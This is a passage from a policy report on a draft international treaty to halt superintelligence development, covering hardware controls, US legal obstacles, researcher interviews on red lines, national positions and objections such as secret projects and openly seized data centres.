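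The paper examines five plans for a halt and finds that all require substantial control over computing hardware. Most also depend on at least some of the measures that are furthest from ready. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by using human inspectors until better chips are available, which makes it more intrusive and more expensive to run.

The ratings cover only technology. The paper rates tracking key researchers as ready, but a government may lack the legal power to do it.

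### Obstacles in American law

The research ban faces the greatest difficulty in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a law that would classify dangerous AI research the way the country already classifies nuclear secrets. The First Amendment protects academic research as speech, so forbidding its publication would be a "prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

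American courts have seldom accepted such a claim. In 1979 a federal district court stopped a magazine from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another paper published similar material, so no higher court ruled. The government could point to the known effects of nuclear weapons in that case, but Mark and Scher note that it has no comparable demonstration for superintelligence. A treaty would not solve this problem, because it cannot override the First Amendment.

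A requirement to get approval before releasing a model is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. Courts are less likely to treat a model's trained parameters as speech, because the parameters instruct a machine and communicate nothing between people. Courts have also often upheld rules on what software does. Even if a court found that the requirement restricted speech, it could uphold the requirement if the law set clear standards, required prompt decisions and allowed appeals. The treaty's limits on training and chips are more like this kind of rule than like censorship.

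Congress would still have to pass a law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and no agency has such authority over AI in general. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an earlier order on AI, is meant to secure supplies rather than restrict them.

Even with a new law, the ordinary procedure for writing rules is slow. White House officials may take 90 days to review a proposal, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review may take another 90. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the drafting. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, it would more than triple in that time. Congress could waive these steps, and rules that concern foreign affairs may already be exempt. Without an exemption, the technical body could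 lower a threshold overnight, but the old one could remain in force under American law for months.

### Researchers' doubts about red lines

The people whose work a treaty would restrict disagree about fixed limits. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether governments should set "red lines" for it, limits that trigger a strong response when a developer crosses them.

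Even supporters said that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, may stop measuring the danger that prompted it, and that a vague one is hard to enforce. They also said a limit could block harmless progress if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

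Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use. Transparency would also help with this problem. A ban on sales would not cover a system that its developer never sells, whereas the treaty's limits apply from the start of training.

The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chosen for their published work or found through workshops and personal contacts, and most did not take part. The interviews also took place before the draft treaty appeared, so they are evidence about fixed limits in general, not about the treaty's specific terms.

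### What governments are prepared to discuss

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. In October, tens of thousands of people began signing a separate statement demanding a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

On 30 November 2026, one month before the Global Call's deadline, Britain was still proposing to begin talks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called that day for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in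 the sand*. None of these would limit training, so a developer could comply and still build more powerful models. The compact might make a later ban easier to verify, because the treaty's drafters would also begin with disclosure and outside checks.

Neither the United States nor China, the two governments essential to the treaty, has moved towards a halt. President Trump has rejected regulation, and China's draft export controls cover what leaves the country, not what its companies develop at home. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China mostly consider runaway AI progress impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. The two governments have agreed on one narrow limit, a 2024 understanding that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

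LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that the United States stop restricting China's access to chips in exchange for China agreeing to ban AI that improves itself. LawAI expects strong resistance because Chinese developers could then catch up or take the lead, but it thinks any agreement would probably require accepting parity. The draft treaty makes a similar concession by normally allowing members to sell AI chips to one another.

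Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They outline a gradual approach, starting with joint declarations and secure lines of communication, then confidential reports on powerful systems, and finally binding limits once each side has tested ways to verify the other's compliance.

### Surveillance, lost benefits and secret projects

One objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers. They would know where every large group of chips was, monitor how it was used and keep track of the scientists able to misuse it. The drafters reply that governments already monitor nuclear plants and restrict sensitive exports, and that narrow legal limits and international oversight could prevent abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge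 of the most powerful technology in history.

That comparison persuades only someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. It also doesn't address a narrower complaint about the Executive Council. The United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and other members would have no vote on rules that bind their laboratories and companies.

The public would also lose a great deal under the treaty. If it had taken effect on publication, general-purpose AI would have stayed at roughly its late-2025 level. The drafters acknowledge that it would give up useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They keep existing models available and exempt specialised systems to reduce the loss, and they argue that avoiding extinction justifies the rest. In the terms of the worked example, the treaty removes the competitive penalty but leaves a very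 large absolute loss. Governments that think the danger is remote would have good reason to refuse to join.

The hardest objection is that a state could gain a decisive lead by secretly continuing development. The drafters expect electricity use, purchases or a worried employee to reveal a large project. They are less confident about detecting small teams working on new algorithms, and they concede that nobody can predict how well the safeguards would work.

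A government might also break the treaty openly. The draft lets members keep their chips, so a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. Other members would have less than two weeks to respond. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but it would end the use of existing AI, and the drafters decided against it. They mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but the treaty text does not include them.
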